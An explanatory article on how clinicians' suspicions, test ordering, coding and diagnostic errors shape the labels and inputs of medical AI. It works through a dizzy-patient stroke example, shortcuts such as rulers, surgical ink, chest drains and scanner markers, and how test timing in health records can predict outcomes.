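# How clinicians' habits and diagnostic errors enter the training data of medical AI

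## From a patient's disease to a training label

Diagnostic AI is software that uses a scan, laboratory results or a written health record to estimate whether a patient has a particular disease. Developers usually build it by supervised learning, in which they collect thousands of past cases, attach an answer, called a *label*, to each, and adjust a statistical model until its output matches the labels. Ideally the label would be the patient's *disease state*, meaning whether the patient has the disease, regardless of what anyone recorded. Nobody can observe that directly, so developers use what the hospital has on file, which may be a doctor's diagnosis, a test result, a radiologist's report or a billing code.

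People produced all of those records by deciding what to ask, whom to test and what to write down, so their habits and mistakes can end up in the model. One patient's case can show most of the ways this happens.

### One dizzy patient

A woman comes to an emergency department with sudden dizziness. In this example, the cause is assumed to be either a disorder of the inner ear's balance organ or a stroke in the posterior circulation, the arteries that feed the brainstem and cerebellum. The inner ear disorder is much more likely. In *Dizziness in the emergency department and risk of stroke*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) pooled 21 studies and estimated that 5.5% of emergency patients with dizziness had a stroke.

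The disease causes symptoms, and the patient has to describe them. Doctors have long asked dizzy patients what the dizziness feels like to help identify its cause, but patients often change their answers. *Diagnostic challenges in posterior circulation ischemic stroke* (Seetge and Tarnutzer, 2026), a review of why doctors miss these strokes, describes a study in which more than half of emergency patients changed their description when asked the same question again five to ten minutes later.

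The clinician forms a suspicion from the description and a short examination, adding a working theory to the evidence from the patient. According to surveys that Seetge and Tarnutzer cite, about 64% of emergency physicians ranked the type of dizziness as its most important attribute, and 69% based clinical decisions on it. A structured eye-movement examination may outperform an early MRI scan when a trained examiner uses it on suitable patients, but only a minority of emergency physicians use such tests. When dizziness is the only symptom, clinicians initially miss roughly half of strokes.

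Clinicians then choose tests largely based on what they suspect. *Prevalence of Stroke and Diagnostic Performance of Emergency MRI* (2025) reports that 35% of dizzy patients get a head scan, while Seetge and Tarnutzer say that about half get a CT scan as their first imaging. The type of scan matters at least as much as whether a patient gets one. In patients with dizziness, CT detects 7% to 28.5% of strokes. Diffusion-weighted MRI, the most sensitive routine scan for fresh strokes, detects about 80%, though it can miss up to 53% of those 10 millimetres across or smaller.

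MRI is nevertheless the natural *reference standard* here, meaning the test, reading or procedure that people treat as correct when they judge a model or another test. But MRI is known to miss some cases. When suspicion persists after a negative scan, Seetge and Tarnutzer advise a second one 3 to 14 days later.

Tired, distracted or less experienced readers make mistakes when they interpret scans, and *Deep learning with noisy labels in medical prediction problems* (2024) lists these mistakes among the sources of label error. A radiologist's conclusions may also rest on blood tests or other results that are not in the image, as Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) point out in *Causality matters in medical imaging*. A developer who trains a model to reproduce such a report from the image alone is asking for information that the image does not contain.

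Next comes the *diagnosis*: what the clinician concluded and wrote down, rightly or wrongly. The neurologist Rastall, in *AI on AI*, a 2025 article on a Johns Hopkins patient-safety blog, uses this same pair of diseases to show how an error disappears. If the clinician recognises the stroke, an MRI follows and the record is correct. If the clinician takes it for an inner ear disorder, the patient often goes home without an MRI, and her file looks just like that of someone who really had an inner ear disorder. It stays that way unless she returns to the same hospital and a physician notices the connection. (Rastall infers, more contentiously, that a model trained on such files can never beat the health system that produced them.)

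Researchers can recover some of these cases afterwards. In *Missed diagnosis of stroke in the emergency department*, Newman-Toker, Moy and colleagues (2014) linked emergency visits to later hospital admissions in nine US states. They looked for people admitted with a stroke whom an emergency department had sent home in the previous 30 days, and counted an earlier diagnosis of benign headache or dizziness as a probable miss. A training set of emergency records alone does not link these visits to the later admissions.

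The diagnosis then becomes a code from a standard list that hospitals use for funding and statistics. Tran, Tham and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy and Usability of Emergency Department Diagnostic Codes*, checked the codes for 300 visits to Tasmania's four public emergency departments. Any clinician there can enter the code, even one who never treated the patient, but it must be entered before discharge. Two reviewers agreed on the grade for 208 of the visits. Of these, 66.8% had a correct code, 15.9% had one too general to audit and only 4.3% had one that was clearly wrong.

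Vague codes may be the bigger problem for a developer. Tran and colleagues note that 27% of emergency visits across Australia are coded as a symptom, a sign or an abnormal finding instead of a disease. The database may well record the woman's condition as "dizziness", which is neither of the two possible diagnoses.

Coding can wrongly add diagnoses as well as miss them. Professional coders usually assign codes to hospital admissions after discharge, for reimbursement. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (2025) warns that these codes do not show when doctors established the diagnosis, and that some represent diseases that doctors only considered. Even for a condition as well defined as a heart attack, the codes catch anywhere from 36% to 94% of cases, according to validation studies cited in *Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining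 health conditions* (2026).

Last, a developer must also choose how to turn the file into a label. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) gives the example of defining cardiovascular disease by whether certain phrases occur in clinical notes. In *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, a 2023 slide presentation, Obermeyer and Mullainathan raise the same issue for heart attacks, asking whether the model is predicting troponin, a protein in the blood, or a pattern on the electrocardiogram.

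The share of dizzy patients found to have a stroke varies widely with how researchers confirm the diagnosis. When Lin and colleagues grouped their studies by method, the share was 24.0% where every patient had an MRI, 5.5% where researchers relied on clinical follow-up and similar checks, and 2.4% where they used only codes or discharge summaries. The 24.0% comes from only two studies with 210 patients in total, and differences between hospitals and their patients probably explain part of the tenfold gap. Even so, if a developer labels from codes, stroke may appear much rarer in the training data than it is among patients.

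### What training does with the label

The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes the *inputs* for one case (pixels, laboratory values, words from the notes) and outputs a probability, say 30% for stroke. The training program compares that probability with the label, adjusts the parameters slightly to shrink the gap, and moves on to the next case. It goes through the whole collection many times.

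The model estimates P(Y | X), the probability of the label Y given the inputs X. Nothing in this procedure refers to the disease. Any feature of X that helps to predict Y gains weight, regardless of why it helps.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, predicted which emergency patients would go on to have a recorded stroke. The strongest predictors included an accidental injury, a benign breast lump, a colonoscopy and sinusitis. Patients with these entries in their records probably see doctors often and get tests, so a stroke, if they have one, gets recorded. That is a likelier explanation than sinusitis causing strokes on that scale.

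Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) observe in *No Fair Lunch* that even a "perfect" model, one with no error on its training data, would reflect the bias in those data.

### Four measures, ten patients

The few measures developers use to report a model's quality all depend on which diagnosis is taken as correct for each patient. In a hypothetical group of ten dizzy patients, two have had a stroke. A model estimates the probability of stroke at 60% and 20% for those two, 30% for a patient with an inner ear disorder, and 10% for each of the other seven. The hospital treats anything above 25% as a positive result.

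*Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the disease (here, stroke) who test positive, in this case one of two. *Specificity* is the share of patients without the disease who test negative, in this case seven of eight. Both change if the hospital moves the cut-off.

*AUROC*, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. It needs no cut-off. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two strokes and eight inner ear disorders make sixteen pairs of one stroke and one inner ear disorder. The model orders fifteen of them correctly, so its AUROC is 15/16, or 0.94. The one it gets wrong pairs the stroke it scored at 20% with the inner ear disorder it scored at 30%.

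*Calibration* is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The ten probabilities add up to 1.8 expected strokes, and there were 2, which is about as close a match as ten patients can show. Halving every probability would cut the expected strokes to 0.9 without changing the AUROC, so a model can rank patients well and still be far off about their risk. *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models* (2021) cites a review of 23 emergency-department studies, which found that they rarely reported calibration.

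Now suppose that clinicians missed the stroke to which the model gave a 20% probability. They recorded an inner ear disorder instead, and the developer uses their records as the reference standard.

| Measure | Judged by disease state | Judged by the record |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 1 of 2 (50%) | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| Specificity | 7 of 8 (87.5%) | 8 of 9 (89%) |
| AUROC | 15 of 16 pairs (0.94) | 9 of 9 pairs (1.0) |
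| Calibration | 1.8 strokes predicted, 2 occurred | 1.8 strokes predicted, 1 recorded |

The model and the patients are the same, but the AUROC is now perfect. Only calibration has worsened, and this is misleading because the model's roughly correct estimate of the number of strokes now looks too high. A developer who tried to correct it would lower the probabilities, making the estimate less accurate.

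### Two senses of "annotation", two routes into the model

Clinicians and machine-learning researchers use the word "annotation" differently. Clinicians mean the marks and notes that people make while caring for a patient, such as an ink line around a mole or a remark in the chart. Machine-learning researchers mean assigning a label to a case. Castro and colleagues use the word this way, with "diagnosis labels" as their example.

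A clinician's label is a *trace of care*, meaning something in an image or record that is there because of what clinicians suspected or did. Test orders and chest drains are also traces of care. So is a radiology report, and it also becomes the source of the training label when a developer runs software over it to extract "stroke: yes" or "stroke: no".

Clinicians' behaviour reaches a model through the inputs or through the labels. The inputs contain traces of care, and the model may learn to use one as a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease and may stop predicting it elsewhere. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists skin markings, chest drains and the side markers on X-rays as examples. For the dizzy patient, the shortcut might be an MRI order. Patients with an order on file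 have far more recorded strokes than patients without one, so the order predicts the label well. But it can't help when a hospital wants the model to help decide who should get an MRI, because no order has been placed yet.

A trace of clinicians' habits or errors in the training data is not enough to show that a model uses it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) distinguishes shortcut learning from a spurious correlation that is in the data but that the model doesn't use. Someone has to check whether the model uses the correlation.

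On the label route, the inputs may be accurate, but the labels are wrong or missing. The missed stroke enters the training data labeled as an inner ear disorder. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* notes that a positive label may be reliable, while the absence of one can mean either that the patient didn't have the disease or that somebody missed it.

Clinicians' judgement shapes some labels more directly than others. Castro and colleagues test for this by asking whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. A laboratory's result from a skin biopsy would not change, but a dermatologist's label of "suspicious", written after looking at the picture, might. They say that a model trained on tumour outlines drawn by hand learns to replicate the radiologists' manual process rather than the true anatomy.

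### One cause behind both routes

A causal diagram, in which an arrow means "causes", makes it easier to see how the routes connect. Jones and colleagues start from a very simple one, with one arrow from the patient's unobserved condition to the image and another from the condition to the label. If these were the only arrows, the condition would be the only link between the image the model receives and the label it has to predict.

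The dizzy patient's diagram also needs the clinician's suspicion. Disease leads to symptoms, which lead to suspicion. One arrow runs from suspicion to the traces of care among the model's inputs, such as the MRI order and the call to a neurologist. Another runs from suspicion through the test, the reading, the diagnosis and the code to the label. The disease still has its own arrow to the inputs, through real signs such as damaged tissue on a scan. The inputs and the label are therefore connected in two ways, through the disease and through the clinician's suspicion.

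Jones and colleagues give a condition under which a dataset has no such side links. They wrote it for features that reveal a patient's sex, race or other group, but it also applies to traces of care. If D is the signs of disease in the inputs, T the traces and Y the label, the condition is P(Y | D, T) = P(Y | D), which means that once the signs are known, the traces add nothing to the prediction of the label. This condition fails for dizziness. Of two patients with identical signs, the one whose doctor ordered an MRI is more likely to get a stroke label, partly because the doctor may have noticed something real that the inputs lack, and partly because a patient without a scan rarely gets the label. Nobody can tell from the training data alone how much each reason contributes.

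Because the clinician thinks of the inner ear instead of a stroke, the inputs contain no MRI order and the label records no stroke. A model that links the absence of an order with the absence of a stroke will be scored as correct on this patient, and will also appear correct on test cases from the same hospital. Removing test orders from the inputs doesn't correct the label, and even with a corrected label an MRI order would still help predict stroke, because clinicians who suspect one are right more often than chance.

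Keeping only the patients who had the definitive test does not solve the problem either. In the skin-cancer example of Castro and colleagues, patients have a biopsy only if the examination of the mole raised suspicion, so a dataset with biopsy-confirmed labels does not represent pigmented moles in general. Similarly, restricting the dizziness data to patients who had an MRI would improve the labels but exclude the people whom nobody suspected of having a stroke.

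## Rulers, ink and chest drains in medical images

A camera or scanner records the patient and anything staff have put on, in or beside the patient. What such an object indicates depends largely on when staff put it there.

A dermatologist who is worried about a mole may place a ruler next to it or mark its position in surgical ink. These marks are made before there is a biopsy result, so they reflect only a suspicion. Dermatologists' suspicions are right often enough that the marks predict melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, but not in a clinic that marks every mole or none. Like an MRI order for dizziness, the marks also can't help a doctor decide whether to be suspicious, because they are made after that decision.

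In a pneumothorax, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung collapses. Doctors may insert a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out. If the drain is visible on the X-ray, somebody has usually made the diagnosis already. A drain can therefore predict the label very well but be useless for finding collapsed lungs that everyone has missed.

Other marks come from the patient's route through the hospital. X-rays carry a letter for the left or right side, printed text, and the faint noise pattern of the machine that took them. An image from a portable scanner suggests that the patient was too ill to go to the X-ray department. These marks appear even when nobody suspected the disease. They predict the label as long as the same kinds of patients go to the same machines. That may change when the hospital buys a new scanner or another hospital installs the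 model.

### The ruler in numbers

Suppose a training set contains photographs of 1,000 skin lesions, 200 melanomas and 800 harmless moles. A ruler appears beside 120 of the melanomas and 80 of the moles. Melanomas therefore make up 60% of the 200 lesions photographed with a ruler and 10% of the 800 photographed without one.

A model that uses only the ruler will output a melanoma probability of 60% when a ruler is present and 10% when it is absent, and it is perfectly calibrated on these data. It also ranks patients fairly well. Among random pairs of one melanoma and one mole, only the melanoma has a ruler in 54% of pairs, and only the mole has one in 4%. The other 42% are ties, which count half, so the AUROC is 0.75.

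Suppose the model is then used in a clinic that photographs every lesion with a ruler and where 20% of lesions are melanomas. It outputs 60% for everyone, so it predicts 600 melanomas per 1,000 patients when there are 200. Its AUROC drops to 0.5 because every patient gets the same score. In a clinic with the same melanoma rate that never uses rulers, it outputs 10% for everyone, half the true rate. This is arguably the more dangerous mistake because it reassures people.

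Real models also use the lesion's appearance. In the training set, a ruler is six times as common beside melanomas (60%) as beside moles (10%). If the ruler counts as evidence independent of the lesion's appearance, it multiplies the odds of melanoma by six. A lesion given a 5% probability of melanoma on appearance alone gets 24% with a ruler in the picture. In the clinic that uses rulers for everyone, all the odds go up sixfold. This leaves the AUROC unchanged, as halving the probabilities did for the dizzy patients, but it puts far more healthy patients above any fixed cut-off.

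### Where the ruler story comes from

A group at Stanford trained a model on about 129,000 images of skin lesions and published the results in *Nature* in 2017. Roberto Novoa, a dermatologist in the group, told The Daily Beast that the model had done as well as board-certified dermatologists on a test set of biopsy images. He also said that dermatologists tend to measure only the lesions that worry them, and that the algorithm was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the image.

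The usual scientific reference is *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018), a short commentary on two letters about such software. Novoa was one of its authors. In a passage about how much skin photographs vary in angle, focus, lighting and pen markings, Narla and colleagues wrote that "the algorithm appeared more likely to interpret images with rulers as malignant", and explained that images with rulers were more often malignant in their dataset. They gave no figure for the size of the effect and didn't describe comparing the same lesion with and without a ruler.

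Later versions are more dramatic. *AI and the ruler* (Alex, 2023), a blog post that tracks down the source, quotes a version that mentions saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affect a model's output. In that version, these methods showed that the ruler influenced the model more than anything else in the picture. It also implies that every image of a cancerous lesion included a ruler. Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* describes a network that turned out "to actually be looking for the presence of a ruler". In a tweet collected by Altmetric, a service that tracks mentions of research papers, the cardiologist Eric Topol called the ruler "the classic medical neural net fake out".

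In that passage, the Stanford group reported a tendency they had noticed, for which they had a sensible explanation. They did not report a saliency analysis, rank the ruler first, or say that the model looked for rulers instead of cancer.

### The same moles with and without ink

The evidence about surgical ink is much stronger because it comes from an experiment. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Winkler and colleagues tested a convolutional neural network, a common type of image model, that was already approved as a medical device in Europe. Its developers had trained it on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images, close-ups taken through a skin microscope.

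The researchers photographed 130 lesions (23 melanomas and 107 benign moles) before and after applying gentian violet, the usual surgical ink. They made a third set of images by manually cropping the ink out of the marked photographs. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they reported.

| | No ink | Ink | Ink cropped out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 22 of 23 (95.7%) | 23 of 23 (100%) | 23 of 23 (100%) |
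| Specificity | 90 of 107 (84.1%) | 49 of 107 (45.8%) | 104 of 107 (97.2%) |
| AUROC | 0.969 | 0.922 | 0.993 |

Ink on the skin raised the number of false alarms from 17 to 58. The detection of one more melanoma means little with so few cases, but the fall in specificity is far too large to be chance. The AUROC fell by less than 0.05, much as the ruler arithmetic would suggest. Because it fell at all, the ink must have raised some lesions' scores more than others'.

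The lesions were the same in all three sets, so the ink almost certainly changed the output. The reason is less clear. Winkler and colleagues suggest that the training images of melanomas "may have" contained more ink than those of moles. Nobody outside the company can easily check this, because the model and its training data are proprietary. Another possible explanation is the ink's colour. Gentian violet is a bluish purple, and bluish areas can be a sign of melanoma under the microscope.

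The network also did better on the cropped images than on images that had never had ink in them. Perhaps other things in the background had been misleading it too, or perhaps it works better when the lesion fills the frame.

Winkler and colleagues advise dermatologists to keep ink out of images meant for medical AI. In *Skin Deep Unlearning*, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2022) consider it highly unrealistic to change every dermatologist's habits, and they worry that dermatologists could perform worse without aids such as ink. Cropping the images also requires an experienced dermatologist, to avoid losing important parts.

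Winkler, Kommoss and colleagues (2021) then ran a similar experiment with scale bars instead of ink. They took images of 130 lesions, again 23 melanomas and 107 moles, and added digital scale bars from several manufacturers. According to Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei, the bias was about as large as with ink, and the effect of a pasted-on ruler did not differ significantly from that of a real one on the skin. This is the closest thing to a proper test of the Stanford anecdote, although it used a different model.

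The strength of the shortcut depends on the image collection. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei wanted to reproduce the ink and ruler effects using public photographs from ISIC, an archive that supplies images for a yearly melanoma-classification contest. To get similar levels of bias, they had to skew the data by deleting images of benign lesions marked with ink and duplicating images of malignant ones marked with ink. They did much the same for rulers. A finding about one company's network therefore doesn't necessarily apply to other skin-cancer models.

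### A ruler also measures

Rulers are a harder case than ink because they show the lesion's size, which is real evidence. Diameter is the D in the ABCD rule that doctors use for suspicious moles, after asymmetry, border and colour, and recommendations for treating skin cancer also depend on size. A close-up with no scale may not show how large the lesion is. Plastic Surgery Practice describes a study led by June Robinson of Northwestern University in which dermatologists estimated lesion size by eye better than medical students and internal medicine residents did. A ruler was significantly more accurate than the dermatologists' estimates.

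A model can use either the reading on the ruler or the ruler's presence. If 140 of the 200 melanomas and 240 of the 800 moles at the clinic that photographs everything with a ruler are wider than 6 millimetres, a model that reads the scale can give wide lesions a 37% probability of melanoma and narrow ones 10%. The diameter remains informative however many photographs contain a ruler. In the terms of Jones and colleagues' condition, the diameter belongs with the signs of disease, D, and the ruler's presence with the traces, T.

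Adding a ruler to a picture of a small, harmless mole should lower the estimated probability of melanoma, or leave it unchanged, if the model reads the scale. It should raise the estimate if the model has learned to associate rulers with melanoma. The scale-bar experiment points towards the learned association, because the diagnoses got worse when extra information about size should have improved them.

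A ruler can also reflect something real that a single photograph can't show, such as recent growth or bleeding. Using the ruler may well make a model more accurate at the clinic where its training data came from. But the model's output then partly repeats the dermatologist's own judgement, and the dermatologist could mistake it for a second opinion.

Cropping out a ruler, or training the network to be insensitive to it, may therefore remove the measurement it provides as well as the sign of a clinician's suspicion.

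### With the lesion blacked out

Ink and rulers are easy to see, but experiments that hide the lesion suggest that skin images also contain useful clues that people can't see, or at least haven't identified. In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020), Bissoto, Valle and Avila trained and tested networks on images in which black areas covered the lesion. They trained on ISIC photographs, then tested on other ISIC photographs and on the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a separate teaching collection.

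| What the network received | AUROC, ISIC | AUROC, Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| The whole image | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Only the skin around the lesion | 0.773 | 0.723 |
| The image with a black box over the lesion | 0.771 | 0.713 |
| The image with a black box over at least 70% of it | 0.711 | 0.715 |

A network given images with no part of the lesion visible still ranked a melanoma above a benign lesion about seven times out of ten. Bissoto and colleagues note that this result beat some benchmarks set by human specialists.

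Some of this may be legitimate, because the skin around a lesion can give context for a diagnosis, and a black area that follows the lesion's outline still shows its size and shape. To test how much the surroundings mattered, Bissoto and colleagues replaced each image's background with the average background of the training set. The AUROC on ISIC fell from 0.863 to 0.815 for the whole image and from 0.711 to 0.598 for the largest black box. So a model can do fairly well from the lesion alone, and much of what the network extracts from a blacked-out image comes from the background.

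These networks received little besides the background, so they had to learn from it. An ordinary network, whose input includes the lesion, might use the background less.

Bissoto and colleagues then looked for the clues the network was using. They checked 2,594 ISIC images and 872 from the Atlas by hand for dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches stuck to the skin. None of these had more than a modest correlation with malignancy. The network might be combining several weak clues, but the researchers think it more likely that the main ones are hard for people to find, such as slight differences in the camera or in how someone used it. If so, removing every ruler would leave most of the problem.

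### Why the chest drain gap shrank

Research on chest drains relies heavily on NIH-CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Its labels come from software that searched the radiologists' reports for diseases. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites the best-known result, by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, who trained a widely used image network, DenseNet-121, to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). Its AUROC was 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. The second figure matters more to a hospital that wants to catch the condition early, since undiagnosed patients don't have drains.

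Pedersen and colleagues tested a newer network, MedCLIP, a vision-language model that learns from both X-rays and medical text. They left its image-processing part unchanged and trained small classifiers on that part's output to recognise pneumothorax in NIH-CXR14. The AUROC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a gap of 0.028, compared with 0.170 for the older network.

The two gaps may not measure the same thing, so they don't establish that newer models have mostly stopped using the drain. For example, the imaginary model that looks only for rulers has an AUROC of 0.95 when melanomas with a ruler are compared with all 800 moles, and 0.45 when melanomas without a ruler are compared with the same moles, a gap of 0.50. But if melanomas with rulers are compared only with moles with rulers, and melanomas without rulers only with moles without them, every pair is a tie. The AUROC is then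 0.5 in both groups and the gap is zero, even though the model still uses nothing but rulers.

Pedersen and colleagues divided patients with and without pneumothorax by whether they had a chest drain. Among patients who all have drains, or who all lack them, the drain can't help a model detect pneumothorax, so even a model that relied heavily on drains might show only a small performance gap between the two groups. The study started from manual drain annotations covering 3,709 images with pneumothorax and none without. Anyone who has only annotations of that kind must compare pneumothorax patients with drains and those without drains against the same set of patients without pneumothorax. If Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did so, they would probably have found a much larger gap.

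The annotations are another difficulty. Pedersen and colleagues used a network's drain annotations for the images without pneumothorax. They looked at five images and found that the network had missed a drain in three. Five is very few, but missed drains put images with drains in the group without them, which tends to make the two groups look alike. As annotated, drains appear in 63% of the test images with pneumothorax and 46% of those without it. On those figures, a model that used only the drain would get an AUROC of about 0.59, so the drain was a poor predictor in this test set.

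Training also differed. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' network was trained on NIH-CXR14, whereas MedCLIP's image encoder had been trained on other collections and was kept fixed, so it couldn't learn a new way to detect drains, although it might already have had one.

There are other signs that MedCLIP may rely on chest drains. Its probabilities for pneumothorax were poorly calibrated and overconfident, slightly less so for patients with drains. Pedersen and colleagues also measured the classifiers' confidence at successive stages of the network. Confidence in the positive cases rose late, which in earlier experiments was typical of small objects that researchers had added to the images. This is only weak evidence that the classifiers relied on drains, since positive cases without a drain showed the same rise. More direct evidence comes from earlier work they cite, in which six models of the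 same general type, including MedCLIP, all did better on X-rays with drains than on those without.

### Which machine took the picture

In the same study, the make of scanner was a clue to pneumothorax that came from the patient's route. The images that Pedersen and colleagues used came from PadChest, a collection of more than 160,000 chest X-rays from a hospital in Alicante, Spain, and were taken on two makes of scanner. In their training data, 0.64% of the Philips images had a pneumothorax label, compared with 0.08% of the Imaging Dynamics images, a nearly eightfold difference. For an enlarged heart the figures were 9.3% and 8.7%, so the make of scanner was almost no help in predicting that condition.

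The AUROCs fit this pattern. For an enlarged heart, the overall figure was 0.905, between the 0.893 for Philips and the 0.917 for Imaging Dynamics. For pneumothorax, it was 0.875 overall, but 0.801 within the Philips images and 0.852 within the others. The overall figure can exceed both only because it also includes pairs of patients from different scanners, and the published numbers imply that the model ordered about 94% of those pairs correctly. Nearly all the patients with pneumothorax were imaged on Philips machines, so a model could do well on these pairs just by giving Philips images higher scores.

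That test set had only 82 positive cases, four of them from Imaging Dynamics, so these figures are uncertain. It's also unclear what the model would have been recognising, because the Imaging Dynamics images have both an "R" in the corner and their own noise pattern. Pedersen and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of the two with their data.

The effect can be larger when developers combine data from several hospitals. Suppose one hospital contributes 1,000 X-rays, of which 30% show pneumonia, and another contributes 1,000, of which 2% do. A model that recognises only the first hospital's marker gets an AUROC of 0.76 without using any information about the lungs. Within either hospital, it does no better than chance. Zech and colleagues (2018) are usually cited for hospital markers on chest X-rays, and *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists them among the researchers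 who showed that imaging models can use signs of the hospital, the equipment or the process of care instead of the disease.

Printed markers also cause problems on bone X-rays. Physics World describes a study in which Paul Yi of the University of Maryland and his colleagues trained networks on 40,561 X-rays of different parts of the arm to tell normal images from abnormal ones. One network received the original images, including the markers that identify the radiographer or the side of the body. Another received the images with black boxes over the markers, and a third received only the markers.

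A radiologist looked at 500 heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influence the output. For the network trained on the original images, 89% of the heat maps centred on the markers. With the markers covered, 91% centred on anatomical features such as bones. The network that had only the markers reached an AUROC of 0.638, so the markers carry some information about whether the X-ray is abnormal.

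The first network must have been getting most of its performance from the anatomy, although the heat maps alone might suggest that it barely used the bones. Its AUROC was 0.844, far higher than the markers could provide, and covering them raised the figure only slightly, to 0.857. Claims that a model "looks at" a ruler or a marker often rest on heat maps like these, which show little about how much the diagnoses would change if the object were gone.

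### Arrows and circles in test questions

Vision-language models can now answer written questions about medical images, and researchers often test them with multiple-choice questions from exams and journals. Many of the images are marked with arrows or circles. The person who drew an arrow usually knew the answer and wanted to show the reader where to look, so the arrow can give away far more of the answer than a dermatologist's ruler does.

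Wang and colleagues audited six sets of such questions. Across 13,940 images, they counted 5,645 cases of leftover text, 4,970 manual marks or overlays, and 955 devices or other materials from treatment. To test whether the marks affected the models' answers, they took 200 images in which a mark seemed to hint at the answer, edited out the mark, and gave the models both versions ten times.

Some models often mentioned the marks in their explanations but lost little accuracy without them. Others lost more, with GPT-5.4-mini dropping by 3.55 percentage points and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B by 3.75. These losses are modest, given that the researchers had picked images with strong hints. A larger problem, unrelated to the marks, was that many of the questions hardly tested the models' ability to read an image. Averaged over 13 configurations of openly available models, accuracy was 62.6% with the image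 and 54.0% with the text alone.

Text in the image rarely revealed the answer or came close to it, with 65 high-risk cases. Devices acted as shortcuts even less often. Wang and colleagues confirmed nine of 1,347 candidates and considered another 48 borderline. They preferred to leave the confirmed cases out of their new question set rather than edit them, because removing a tube or a metal plate changes the image's medical content. In some questions, the model has to find the chest tube itself.

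## Note length, test orders and timing in health records

Traces of care are harder to spot in a written health record than a ruler is in a photograph, because a trace may be only the existence of an entry or the time on it. A worried clinician orders more tests, repeats them sooner and perhaps writes more. Statisticians call it *informative missingness* when the presence or timing of a measurement is evidence about the patient, whatever the result.

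### Two patients with the same blood count

Suppose two patients each have a white blood cell count of 7,000 per microlitre, in the middle of the normal range of about 4,000 to 10,000. One had the test during an afternoon appointment, while a doctor ordered the other patient's test at 3 a.m. The second patient is probably sicker, because doctors rarely order blood tests at that hour for people who seem well.

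A model can learn this even if its developers never intended it to. Most models need the same inputs for every patient, so developers have to decide how to handle tests a patient never had. If they add a column recording whether each test took place, the model receives the clinician's decision directly. If they fill the gaps with estimates, some of the pattern of testing can remain. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a model whose developers filled in missing values for 39 blood measurements. They acknowledge that the prediction model could still partly detect which measurements were real, and they ran control analyses to see how much this contributed.

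Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured the effect of test timing at two large Boston hospitals. They checked whether the hospitals' records listed each of the 669,452 patients treated there in one year, 2005 to 2006, as alive three years after that year ended. Overall, patients with a normal white cell count were more likely to survive (94.3%) than those with a low count (86.7%) or a high one (87.9%). But the timing of the test could cancel out or reverse this advantage.

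| Normal count | Survived | Abnormal count | Survived (low count) | Survived (high count) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test at 4 a.m. | 85.4% | Test at 4 p.m. | 93.0% | 91.4% |
| Test on a Sunday | 87.8% | Test on a Wednesday | 87.4% | 88.8% |
| Less than a day after the previous test | 78.9% | At least a year after the previous test | 97.4% | 95.3% |

A 4 a.m. blood test can be routine rather than a sign that somebody was worried about the patient. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a review of what hospital data can reveal about daily body rhythms, reports that hospitals routinely collect blood in the early morning so that the results are ready for doctors' rounds three or four hours later. The hour may therefore show only that the patient had been admitted to hospital. Agniel and colleagues found that whether patients were in hospital, in the emergency department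 or at a clinic explained some, but not all, of the link between the hour of a test and survival.

Researchers can also mistake the effects of the hospital's schedule for biology. The same review describes a 24-hour rhythm in the blood sugar of critically ill patients, which researchers first attributed to the body clock. Later work found that at least part of it came from staff testing the sicker patients more often.

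### The order, the timing and the result

Agniel and colleagues extended the analysis to 272 kinds of laboratory test. In one experiment, they ignored the results and asked only whether having had each test was linked to survival, after accounting for age, sex and race. They found a link for 233 of the tests (86%). For 211 of these, patients who had the test were less likely to survive. For the other 22, they were more likely to survive, so an order can be a sign of health as well as of illness. These 22 included cholesterol and prostate tests, which doctors at the two hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups.

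This experiment left out the test results, so it can't show whether an order predicts survival better than the result does. A second experiment compared the results with the timing, meaning the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the previous test of the same kind. It covered the 210 kinds of test for which enough patients had two consecutive tests. For 36 of them, neither the results nor the timing improved on predictions from age, sex and race. Of the remaining 174, timing predicted survival better than the results did for 118 (68%), and using both was best for 127. The most useful single variable was more often the gap between tests (76 kinds) than the result (56).

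The models were deliberately simple, and each used only one kind of test. A model that also has the patient's diagnoses, drugs and other results would probably depend less on the hour of a single blood count. The models also predicted survival rather than a diagnosis, and Agniel and colleagues warn that a survival model built this way might be useful only at the two hospitals that supplied the data. Their results still show that the timing of a test can be as informative as its result, which is reason enough to check whether a diagnostic model uses timing.

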